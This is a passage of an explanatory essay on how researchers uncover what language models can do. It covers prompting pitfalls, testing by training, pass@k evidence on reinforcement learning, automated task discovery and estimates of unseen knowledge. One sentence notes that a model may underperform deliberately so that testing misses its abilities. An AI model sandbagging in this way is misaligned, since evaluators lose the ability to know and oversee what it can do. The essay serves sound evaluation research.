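Liu and colleagues criticize the quantization model for treating skills as independent, since many skills build on others. When they tracked their 91 tasks through training, models mostly learned combined tasks after their components. The order was also similar from one model to another, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Liu and colleagues also note that the groups found by QDG often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret.

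Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, added dependencies to the theory. They predict that the time needed to learn a quantum $q$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the fraction of examples that need it and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard it is to learn for a model that already has the set of quanta $I$. For example, computing $x^8$ directly may be hard, but it becomes much easier for a network that has learned to square numbers and only has to do so three times. A rare skill can therefore come before a common one if the model already has its components.

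One test of the theory used puzzles that combine two odd-or-even questions. One question alone determines the answer half the time, so a network that has learned only that question should have an average loss of half a bit. In the highlighted example, the loss levelled off at about half a bit, then fell when the network learned the other question.

They also studied a small network trained to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. Its training data contained only 300 numbers. They recovered 13 candidate quanta from the record of how the network learned and used them to build a simpler network, which chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. The parts of the simpler network associated with zeros inside a number, as in 3002, were only weakly active, and the original network made its largest errors on such numbers.

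Minniti and colleagues then wrote a short program for naming numbers and used its structure to guide the training of another network. Its accuracy on numbers with zeros inside them was 89.0%, compared with 61.7% for the same kind of network without this guidance. This is one of the few cases in which breaking a model into skills revealed one it had learned badly and researchers could then supply what was missing. But they already knew the rules for naming numbers and had used them to label the quanta. They haven't yet tested the method on ordinary text, for which nobody has a complete set of rules.

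### Does learning come in discrete pieces?

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their "riskiest assumption" was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. Predictions of most tokens improve gradually as models grow. The theory can explain this if each of those tokens depends on many quanta, but enough small steps can approximate any smoothly falling loss curve. A smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

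The theory also predicts that, with $\alpha = 0.083$, the loss should fall during training with an exponent of about 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06 on Pythia models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the theory usually predicts too small an exponent, rather than too large a one as here. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, which predicts the same exponent for training time as for model size. The Domino model also assumes discrete skills, so these errors count more against the original theory's account of when skills are learned than against the idea that skills are discrete.

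POLCA's results seem to support discreteness, because some smooth loss curves split into parts with visible jumps. The count of "hidden breakthroughs" is weaker evidence than its name suggests. For each curve, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the moment of greatest acceleration and checked whether it typically came after the mean loss had levelled off. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the count shows that some learning happened late but not that it was sudden.

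A sudden improvement in performance can also hide gradual learning inside the network. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that slowly built up internal features while their performance barely improved, then mastered the whole task at once.

The order in which models learned skills in Liu and colleagues' study is weak evidence against discreteness. The order was consistent across models when the researchers used the time a model first reached a fixed accuracy, but not when they used the time it reached a certain share of its own best accuracy. If models learned each task all at once, the two measures should give nearly the same order. However, a model that never does well on a task can still reach most of its own best score, so noise on those tasks might explain the difference.

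Both views may be right for different data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* models datasets as either one large, smooth structure or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. A model improves on the smooth structure by approximating it more finely, and on the clusters by learning one subtask after another, as in the quantization model. Text may well contain both kinds of structure. For example, a model probably learns a country's capital all at once but develops a feel for a novelist's rhythm gradually.

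Sorting predictions can be useful even if learning is gradual. For example, susceptibilities can be used to group tokens that a trained model predicts in similar ways, regardless of how suddenly it learned them. But if there are no sharp boundaries between skills, the number of groups depends partly on the method's settings, and there is no single correct number of skills that a model has or lacks.

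## What does success or failure at a task prove?

Once somebody has named a task, the obvious way to test whether a model has learned it is to have the model try it, but the result can be misleading. A model can fail at a task it has learned because the prompt was unclear, or succeed at one it hasn't learned because the answer was in its training data. Training the model a little on the task makes failure more informative, but if the model then succeeds, the extra training may have created the ability rather than revealed it.

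### Ten failed prompts

In July 2020, Gwern reminded people trying out GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means generating text by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In Gwern's experience, when GPT-3 seemed to fail, another prompt or setting nearly always worked eventually.

Failures are still evidence, and we can estimate how strong it is. Suppose we start out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have some ability. Suppose also that each prompt we write would reveal the ability 30% of the time if the model had it, and never if it didn't. After ten failures, the probability that the model has the ability is

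$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.7^{10} + 0.5} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7%. But this treats the ten prompts as independent, and ten prompts by the same person usually have a lot in common. They might all demand an immediate answer, for example. If there is a 20% chance that the whole family of prompts is wrong, so that none of them could ever work, a model with the ability fails all ten with probability

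$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 0.22$$

and the probability that it has the ability is still 18%. A thousand more prompts of the same kind would only lower this to about 17%. Ten prompts from an unrelated family, with the same chances of failing, would lower it to about 5%. So after a few failures, it's much better to try something different than to keep rewording the same request.

The 20% is the weak point of this calculation because it stands for ways of asking that nobody has thought of yet, and we can't measure how many of those there are. We can only look at how often people have found one after a model was already in use.

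### Abilities that turned up late

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" before a GPT-3 model's answer. The same model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems. Earlier prompts had asked for the answer right away, so the network had to finish the whole calculation before writing its first token. Rewording those prompts would not have helped much if they still asked for an immediate answer.

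Chess is another example. The chat models available in September 2023 played badly and often made illegal moves. But when OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct that month, users found that it played well if the prompt looked like the record of a game from a chess database. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that it played at about 1,750 Elo, better than most casual players, although it made an illegal move in 16% of its games.

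The method of choosing tokens can also hide an ability. Many testers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the model always outputs the most probable token. Suppose a model gives a wrong first token a probability of 51% and the right one 49%. At temperature zero it fails every time, while with ordinary sampling it starts correctly about half the time. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* wrote that some widely repeated examples of GPT-3's errors arose this way. The commenter added that people like to share good samples and critics like to share bad ones even more, so neither kind of anecdote shows how often a model succeeds.

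A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case even a good prompt and sensible settings won't show what it can do.

### When success misleads

Success at a task can be less conclusive than Gwern's maxim makes it sound, depending on what we take it to show. A model that gives the right answer to a famous puzzle knows that answer, but it may not be able to solve other puzzles of that kind. To find out, a tester can change the numbers, write a new puzzle that can't have been in the training data, or read the model's reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that if the reasoning doesn't support the answer, we should expect the model to do poorly on new problems.

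The person who writes the prompt can also be responsible for part of a success, so a test may measure the person and the model together. nost points out that someone who tries many prompts, reads the results and fixes what went wrong is using their own knowledge of language and of the task.

Trying many prompts and keeping the best one also selects for luck. Suppose a model is only guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions. Any one prompt has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If someone tries 100 prompts, and the guesses are independent for each prompt, the best one has about an 88% chance of getting at least 15 right. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

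The computer scientist Ernest Davis ran this kind of check on an admired prompt designed to make GPT-3 reply "yo be real" to nonsensical questions and answer sensible ones normally. Davis added three examples and the option of saying "I don't know", then reported every question he tried. GPT-3 dismissed three meaningful questions as nonsense and answered "I don't know" to at least five easy ones. When he ran some of the questions with the original prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". The prompt had some effect, but it didn't bring out a general ability to tell sense from nonsense.

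### Testing by training

nost argues that prompting is the wrong kind of test for a text predictor. If you want to know whether a mouse can solve a maze, you put food at the end. The mouse then has a reason to use whatever ability it has. A base model has no such reason, because its training only ever rewarded it for predicting how a text continues, and many texts continue with mistakes. If a prompt looks like the homework of a weak student, a good predictor will predict a weak student's errors. Karvonen's chess network seems to have played below its ability after random opening moves for this reason.

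Training the model on the task is the equivalent of putting food in the maze. You can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labeled examples, or make it part of an agent that gets a reward for completing the task. Either way, the model receives a direct signal about what the tester wants. nost called this "ecological evaluation".

Prompting also makes models hard to compare, because a larger model may score higher by being better at the task or by being better at identifying which task the prompt is about. nost describes experiments by the writer janus on GPT-3's translations from French. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 often printed a blank line or another French phrase instead of a translation. An average score can't distinguish a model that translates everything badly from one that translates well half the time and otherwise produces no translation. The results suggested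 that GPT-3 was closer to the second, and that examples in the prompt helped mainly by making the request clear. As nost says, nobody could learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, so a model that translates after seeing them must have learned French already.

nost's main evidence was that GPT-3, when prompted, had only matched the much smaller BERT-Large after fine-tuning. GPT-3's prompts usually contained 10 to 100 solved examples. BERT-Large had generally seen more, but on some of the tests only a few hundred. nost saw two possible explanations. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores showed, or making a network 500 times larger had added hardly any ability. nost wrote that no one knew which was right, and that no amount of prompting could settle it.

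Four months later, in November 2021, nost added that "no one knows" had been wrong. A paper from March of that year had introduced P-tuning, in which training adjusts a prompt made of numbers instead of words. With P-tuning, GPT models did about as well as BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. So ordinary prompts had failed to show much of what those GPT models could do. nost didn't know of a similar result for a model as large as GPT-3, so it was still unclear how much ordinary prompts understated GPT-3's abilities.

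Like prompting, fine-tuning works only for tasks that somebody has already thought of, because somebody has to supply the examples.

### Did the training teach the task?

The usual objection to testing a model by training it is that the training may teach the ability it is meant to reveal. In response, nost said that you can get the benefits of full fine-tuning by changing only the network's bias terms, which are constants added at each unit and make up a small fraction of its parameters. Changing them mostly makes patterns the network already detects more or less prominent, so it seems unlikely to create a complex skill.

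This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because thousands of small adjustments can add up to something new. We need a comparison to find out whether they did.

The simplest comparison is to give the same training to a network that has had no pretraining. If it learns the task as quickly as the pretrained model, the ability came from that training. If the pretrained model needs 100 examples and the other network needs 100,000, most of what the task requires came from pretraining. Even then, the pretrained model may not have had the complete ability beforehand, just as a Spanish speaker learns Italian faster than most people without already knowing it.

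It is more convincing to test the model on things that the training examples couldn't have taught. After fine-tuning on 100 French sentences, we can ask for translations of words that don't appear in any of them. We can also keep the number of examples so small that they don't contain enough information. The answers to 100 questions with four options each carry at most 200 bits. A model can learn from 200 bits which kind of answer we want, but not the vocabulary of a language. (The questions themselves may teach it something, so this is a guide and not a strict bound.)

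Finally, we can apply the same method to saved versions of a model from different points in its pretraining. If the method works equally well on all of them, the method is probably teaching the task. If it fails on every version up to a certain point and succeeds on every later one, something in the model must have changed at that point.

### Abilities that prompts can't yet reach

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, using small networks that generate images. They trained the networks on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. Then they prompted the networks for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The prompts were lists of numbers specifying color and size.

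With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal activations, and exaggerating the prompt by asking for a more intense blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps on.

For roughly 2,000 steps, then, the networks could draw small blue circles but didn't when given ordinary prompts. The two methods didn't simply supply the missing skill, because neither worked before about 6,000 steps. They also started working at almost the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if each taught the network something different. Neither the loss nor the accuracy on ordinary prompts showed that anything had happened at that point.

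Park and colleagues also took the part of a fully trained network that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the same network. With this part swapped in, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the special methods. This suggests that the network first learned to combine size and color, and only later learned to connect that ability to its prompts.

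A network can gain an ability long before its normal output shows it, and the output may never show it. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a network had to generate women wearing hats, though it had seen none in training. After two million steps, it still produced women without hats. When the researchers changed its activations directly, it produced women with hats. Its accuracy with this method had started to rise after about 500,000 steps.

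These were small networks, most of them trained on artificial pictures with two properties, and language models may not learn the same way. The researchers also knew exactly which property they wanted to change. But the experiment answers the objection about teaching better than most tests of language models do, because it includes versions of the network on which the method fails. Researchers have also used probes to measure knowledge that doesn't show in a language model's output.

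### Counting a success in any of k tries

The disagreement about revealing and teaching came up again in 2025, over reinforcement learning, which developers now routinely use after pretraining. In the version at issue, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. Scores on mathematics and programming rise a lot. The question is whether the model has gained new abilities or become more reliable at things the base model could already do. If it has only become more reliable, base models have many abilities that we miss when we give them one try per problem.

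Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they draw $n$ attempts, count the number $c$ that are correct, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ include none of the correct ones. If one of the 64 attempts is correct, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@8 is 12.5% and pass@64 is 100%.

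The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, A scores 1% and B scores 50%. With 256 attempts, A scores 92% and B still scores 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They used reinforcement learning to train a base model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. On those problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems held out from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Other base models also caught up with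 their trained versions as the number of attempts grew, and the same happened on programming tasks and problems with pictures.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a high school math competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a group of programming problems, the trained version solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. They concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose a few.

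One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model writes. If none of its attempts at a problem is correct, there is no correct solution to make more probable. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model could go beyond what its base model could solve, with a clearly higher pass@k for every $k$ they tried.

### Lucky guesses

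A high pass@k might be partly luck. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on these problems.

To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, after they removed problems that were easy to guess and one ambiguous case. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a program has to pass all its tests. But the sample of difficult mathematics problems was very small.

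*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than before it at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This suggests that at least some of the base model's apparent advantage at large $k$ came from correct answers with faulty reasoning. But faulty reasoning wouldn't explain Yue and colleagues' programming results.

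### Finding new solutions, or finding them more often

Other replies concern the kind of training or task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems, usually from easy to hard.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied models that can search a set of documents. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", a model has to search for the director, then use the name in another search. Of 100 questions like this, the base model solved 77 in at least one of 64 attempts, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and failed one that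 the base model solved. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, each model solved three that the other didn't.

Gaining five questions and losing one is weak evidence of improvement. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least this favorable would occur 11% of the time. The model also gained five and lost one on questions where the searches were independent, which weakens the researchers' argument that the gain is specific to questions where one search depends on another. The base model may also be able to answer a question it missed 64 times, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

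The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training problems. This model solved only 73 of the questions with dependent searches. Nine questions were solvable after reinforcement learning but not after fine-tuning, and one was solvable only after fine-tuning. This is a problem for testing by training, since fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it could do before. A failure after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove the original model lacked the ability.

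*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, which did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. But 16 attempts aren't many, since base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

A drop in score can also be hard to interpret when the test is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It treats the crossing of the pass@k curves from before and after training as "the whole story". But the test had 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20.

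Whether reinforcement learning helps seems to depend on what the model has already learned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which the same training recipe greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models. It attributes the difference to the Qwen models' earlier training on text rich in reasoning, which had taught them to correct themselves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that reinforcement learning could carry a skill over to a new kind of context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

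### Two operations on five digits

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on whether the base model ever writes a complete correct solution and whether it can carry out each step. If it can do both, training makes its successes more frequent. If it can carry out each step but almost never combines them, training may teach it to combine them, provided it succeeds by chance often enough to get some reward. If it can't carry out one of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

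To test this, Qu used two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

Qu taught both operations to three small language models but never showed them a sequence that mixed the two. Each model could then perform either operation alone almost perfectly. None solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, but the third, Gemma, solved 47.6% of the problems on average with a single attempt.

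The training logs show that Gemma could already solve 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before the reinforcement learning began. Those rare successes were apparently enough for the training to build on, which would explain the difference. A test with 9,600 attempts had missed this very weak ability.

The other two models improved once they had seen worked examples. After 100 examples of mixed sequences, one of them solved 18% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised that to 48%. So in this case the training enabled the model to solve many more problems within 64 attempts, rather than only making it more reliable on problems it already solved. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts we allow the base model, since even a program that wrote random tokens would eventually solve every problem if it had unlimited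 attempts.

These are toy problems for small models, and ordinary tasks in text don't divide so neatly into steps. But another of Qu's results suggests that testing the steps separately can be misleading. Some of the models had learned F on its own and had seen G only inside 300 mixed sequences. One of them solved 9% of the mixed problems at least once, which required applying G correctly, but it was right only 1% of the time when Qu asked it to perform G alone.

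## Can other models search for unknown abilities?

Prompting and fine-tuning can test a model only on tasks that somebody has already named, and people name tasks slowly, even in a project as large as BIG-bench. A language model can write a new task in seconds, so researchers have had one model invent thousands of tasks for another. This finds many tasks with little effort, but it's less clear that it finds the ones people would have missed.

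### One model sets tasks for another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) describe a method in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks and another, the "subject", attempts them. The same model can do both jobs. The method keeps an archive of tasks that starts with a few trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly.

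In each round, the scientist receives an earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of several others, and proposes a new family of tasks. It writes the family as a short Python program containing two specific tasks, the instructions for the subject and a way of scoring the answers. The program can check an arithmetic answer against the correct number, but it sends a short story to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which judges whether the story follows the instructions.

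The scientist then sees how the subject did on this draft and has up to five rounds to fix mistakes or change the difficulty. To filter for novelty, a program finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new" by comparison. Finally, the subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step before each answer, and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The archive keeps both successes and failures, so later proposals can build on either.

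### 1,330 tasks for GPT-4o

In the main run, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. It made 5,000 proposals, of which 1,330 passed the novelty filter. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 25 groups, such as recipes, code, poetry and legal texts. GPT-4o passed every task in the legal group but only 55% of those in advanced mathematics. The run cost $450. Lu and colleagues describe this as about $0.10 per task, which counts every proposal. The cost per task that passed the filter was about $0.34.

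The researchers also paid people with experience using language models to check the results. They judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of approved answers that were right with the share of right answers that were approved, and a perfect score is 1. If half the answers were right, a judge that approved everything would score 0.67.

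Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated "very difficult". As difficulty rose, the success rate fell steeply according to people but hardly changed according to the automatic judge. So the judge probably approves too many wrong answers on hard tasks, which are the ones we most want to know about. But people's verdicts are uncertain too, because they had at most two minutes per task, which isn't long enough to check a difficult proof.

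### Surprising results that need a second look

In one surprising failure, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12.

One surprising success was a logic puzzle about five houses whose owners have different nationalities, pets and drinks. Lu and colleagues describe it as a new variant with 17 clues that they couldn't find online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues, which match those of a famous puzzle printed in *Life International* magazine in 1962 one by one. GPT-4o gave the published answer, that the Norwegian drinks water and the Japanese man owns the zebra, so it may have remembered the answer.

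In another reported success, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. The front view showed a square base 4 units on each side and a triangular top 3 units high, for a total height of 7 units. The side view was 5 units tall, so no object could fit both. GPT-4o described a pyramid that was both 3 units high and 5 units high in total. The answer passed, and the researchers presented it as good spatial reasoning.

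Some of the failures are also doubtful because each family has two tasks, and the appendix may pair one task's instructions with the answer to the other. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist, it asked GPT-4o for a cipher made of color words, but the printed answer uses animals. In the same appendix, a request for a sentence in Lojban is followed by an answer in Ithkuil, another invented language. The wrong sum could have the same explanation, since an answer of "10" doesn't show which sum it belongs to.

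Finding the surprising results among 1,330 tasks was difficult. People marked about 37% of the results as surprising, far too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's guesses about what people would find surprising didn't match the researchers' views. Although the search was automated, the researchers still had to read through many results and choose the examples by hand.

### Whose abilities does the search reveal?

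At the end of the run, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search hadn't yet uncovered everything GPT-4o can do. They are surely right, but the 20% is a weak measure of how much was left. A task can count as new without requiring a new skill, if it asks for a familiar skill in a new setting, such as a recipe for a different kind of guest. The filter also relies on GPT-4o to judge what is interesting, and a stricter filter would have given a lower number.

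The tasks found also depend on which model is the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as scientist, its 5,000 proposals produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Nine of these groups, containing 22% of the tasks, have "quantum" in their names, such as "Quantum-inspired narrative creation and analysis". GPT-4o was still the subject, so the focus on quantum physics must have come from Claude.

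Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a collection is a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but it may reflect the scientist more. When GPT-4o set tasks for Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the topics were broadly the same as before, although Llama failed far more of the tasks. The search did adapt to Llama in difficulty, which the scientist could adjust after seeing Llama's results.

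Using several models as scientists would help, as Lu and colleagues recommend. But models that learned from much of the same text probably overlook many of the same tasks, so adding more models may not find those tasks.

### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many butterfly species they haven't caught. The Good–Turing estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, uses the number of species caught only once.

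Suppose we ask a model to name a theorem 100 times. It names 20 theorems once each, 15 twice, 10 three times and 5 four times. To estimate the chance that the next answer is new, we can remove each answer in turn and check whether the same theorem appears among the other 99. Only the 20 answers whose theorems were named once have no match, so the chance is about 20 out of 100, or 20%.

We can also estimate how many new theorems would appear if we kept asking. Let $n$ be the number of answers so far and $n_s$ the number of theorems named exactly $s$ times. Suppose a certain theorem comes up $\lambda$ times on average in $n$ answers, and that its appearances are independent. The chance that it's absent from the first $n$ answers but appears in the next $tn$ is

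$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda t - \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!} + \frac{(\lambda t)^3}{3!} - \cdots\right)$$

The chance that it appears exactly $s$ times in the first $n$ answers is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^s/s!$, so each term on the right is one of these chances multiplied by a power of $t$. Adding up over all theorems gives the expected number of new ones:

$$U(t) \approx t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \cdots$$

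In our example, another 100 answers ($t = 1$) should contain about $20 - 15 + 10 - 5 = 10$ new theorems. But for another 300 answers ($t = 3$), the formula gives $60 - 135 + 270 - 405 = -210$, which is impossible. When $t$ is greater than 1, the powers of $t$ magnify small random variations in the counts into large errors.

Statisticians have a way to reduce this problem, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The method multiplies the $s$-th term by the probability of getting at least $s$ heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1/(t+1)$. This shrinks the later terms most, and the sum stops after $k$ terms. The researchers tried 6, 8 and 10 for $k$ and chose the value that best predicted held-out answers.

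### How many theorems does a model know?

Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, removed duplicates, and estimated how many theorems each model would have named if they had requested 100 times as many additional lists.

The estimates sometimes changed the models' ranking. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. GPT-3.5 had more theorems at every frequency, from rarely named to often named, but GPT-4o's counts fell more sharply as frequency rose. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o had more rare theorems still to name. The estimated ranking makes sense, since GPT-4o is the newer and stronger model.

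Other results are much less plausible as measures of knowledge. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an estimated total of 1,331 theorems, more than GPT-4o, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 201. Claude surely knew more than 201 theorems, but it probably gave very similar lists each time, and the method counts only theorems that appear in the lists. For diseases, one Qwen model named 763 and had an estimated total of 763, which would mean it couldn't name any more.

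The estimate depends on the prompt and how we sample tokens, as well as on the model. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised it. Famous theorems dominate the answers, and the most common ones often take up more than 5% of a model's list. A model might be able to explain an obscure theorem if we asked about it by name, yet almost never list it. If a thousand theorems each have a one in a trillion chance of appearing in an answer, 600,000 answers will almost certainly include none of them.

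Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding some of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. But their main estimates extend to 100 times the number of answers they had.

They chose 100 because the estimates stopped growing noticeably at around 80. But the formula would level off whatever the model had learned. With $k = 6$, the weights on $n_1$ to $n_6$ approach 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1 as $t$ grows, so the estimate approaches a fixed number even if the model has learned infinitely many rare theorems. It's safer to treat the results as predictions of what a few more rounds of the same question would produce than as the total a model has learned.

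The method also needs items that a program can check and count. Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it, and that even proof techniques would be hard to count, because a program can't easily identify which ones a proof uses.

Applying the estimate to automated task discovery would be harder still. The estimate assumes independent draws, but the scientist is shown earlier tasks and told to propose something different. Researchers could instead give the scientist the same starting prompt thousands of times and count the kinds of task that appear only once. They would need a rule for when two tasks are of the same kind, and the result would still leave out any kind that the scientist would almost never propose.

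### Predicting results on untested tasks

Since no one can test a model on every possible task, another approach is to measure its broad abilities and use them to predict how it will do on other tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rate how much each test question demands of various abilities, following written criteria. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, describes 18 scales from 0 to 5. A basic sum would rate low on quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof much higher. Other scales cover logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same approach to choose smaller sets of test questions.

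A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if it answers 70% of questions correctly at level 3 and 30% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5. We should expect that model to fail a new task at level 5 on that scale, even if the task requires little of its other abilities.

The researchers made ability profiles for 15 models and trained separate programs, called assessors, to predict success on individual questions. Microsoft reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, better than traditional methods. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed, because if a model gets 80% of the questions right, predicting success every time is 80% accurate. A co-author of the *Nature* paper writes in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the method also works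 out of distribution (on tasks unlike those used to develop it), but acknowledges a likely bias in favor of the method.

The profiles can also explain results that seem to conflict. The same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. Without the demand ratings, somebody might draw opposite conclusions from the two tests about whether the model can reason.

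This approach lets us learn more from a list of tests, but somebody still has to supply each new task before anyone can rate it. It also assumes that the scales cover what makes a task hard for a model. Zhou and colleagues based many of them on research into the abilities of humans and animals. They acknowledge that every such scheme reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it. But the BrainBench results showed that the same things aren't always hard for people and for models. A scale for recognizing writers by their style might be useful for a language model, but few psychologists would think to include one.

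Another option is to infer abilities from test results. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, a statistical method called factor analysis can treat those tests as depending on a common ability. Zhou and colleagues cite one study that found three such abilities and another that found only one. Factor analysis doesn't require a list of abilities in advance, but it can't reveal an ability that none of the chosen tests uses.

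### Tasks that a model can't propose

An important objection to automated discovery is that a scientist model can propose only tasks it can describe, and can learn from them only if something can score the answers. If models, like people, have abilities they can't describe, asking a model what to test will miss many of them. For example, a model that can recognize a journalist's style may not be able to identify the habits of style it relies on, or even propose the task.

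The objection is weaker for tasks that are easier to set than to solve, such as factoring the product of two large primes. The program that sets the task already has the answer, so neither the scientist nor the judge needs to be able to factor the number. A scientist can therefore set tasks it can't solve, as long as it can describe them. Stronger models would probably set better tasks, and Lu and colleagues suggested using reasoning models as scientists.

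The rules of their experiments kept the scientist from testing other tasks. It had to write all of the data for a task itself and couldn't use the internet or read files, so it couldn't show the subject an unpublished review and ask who wrote it, or describe the methods of a real experiment and ask for the result. It could make up a review or an experiment, but then there would be no human author to identify or real result to predict.

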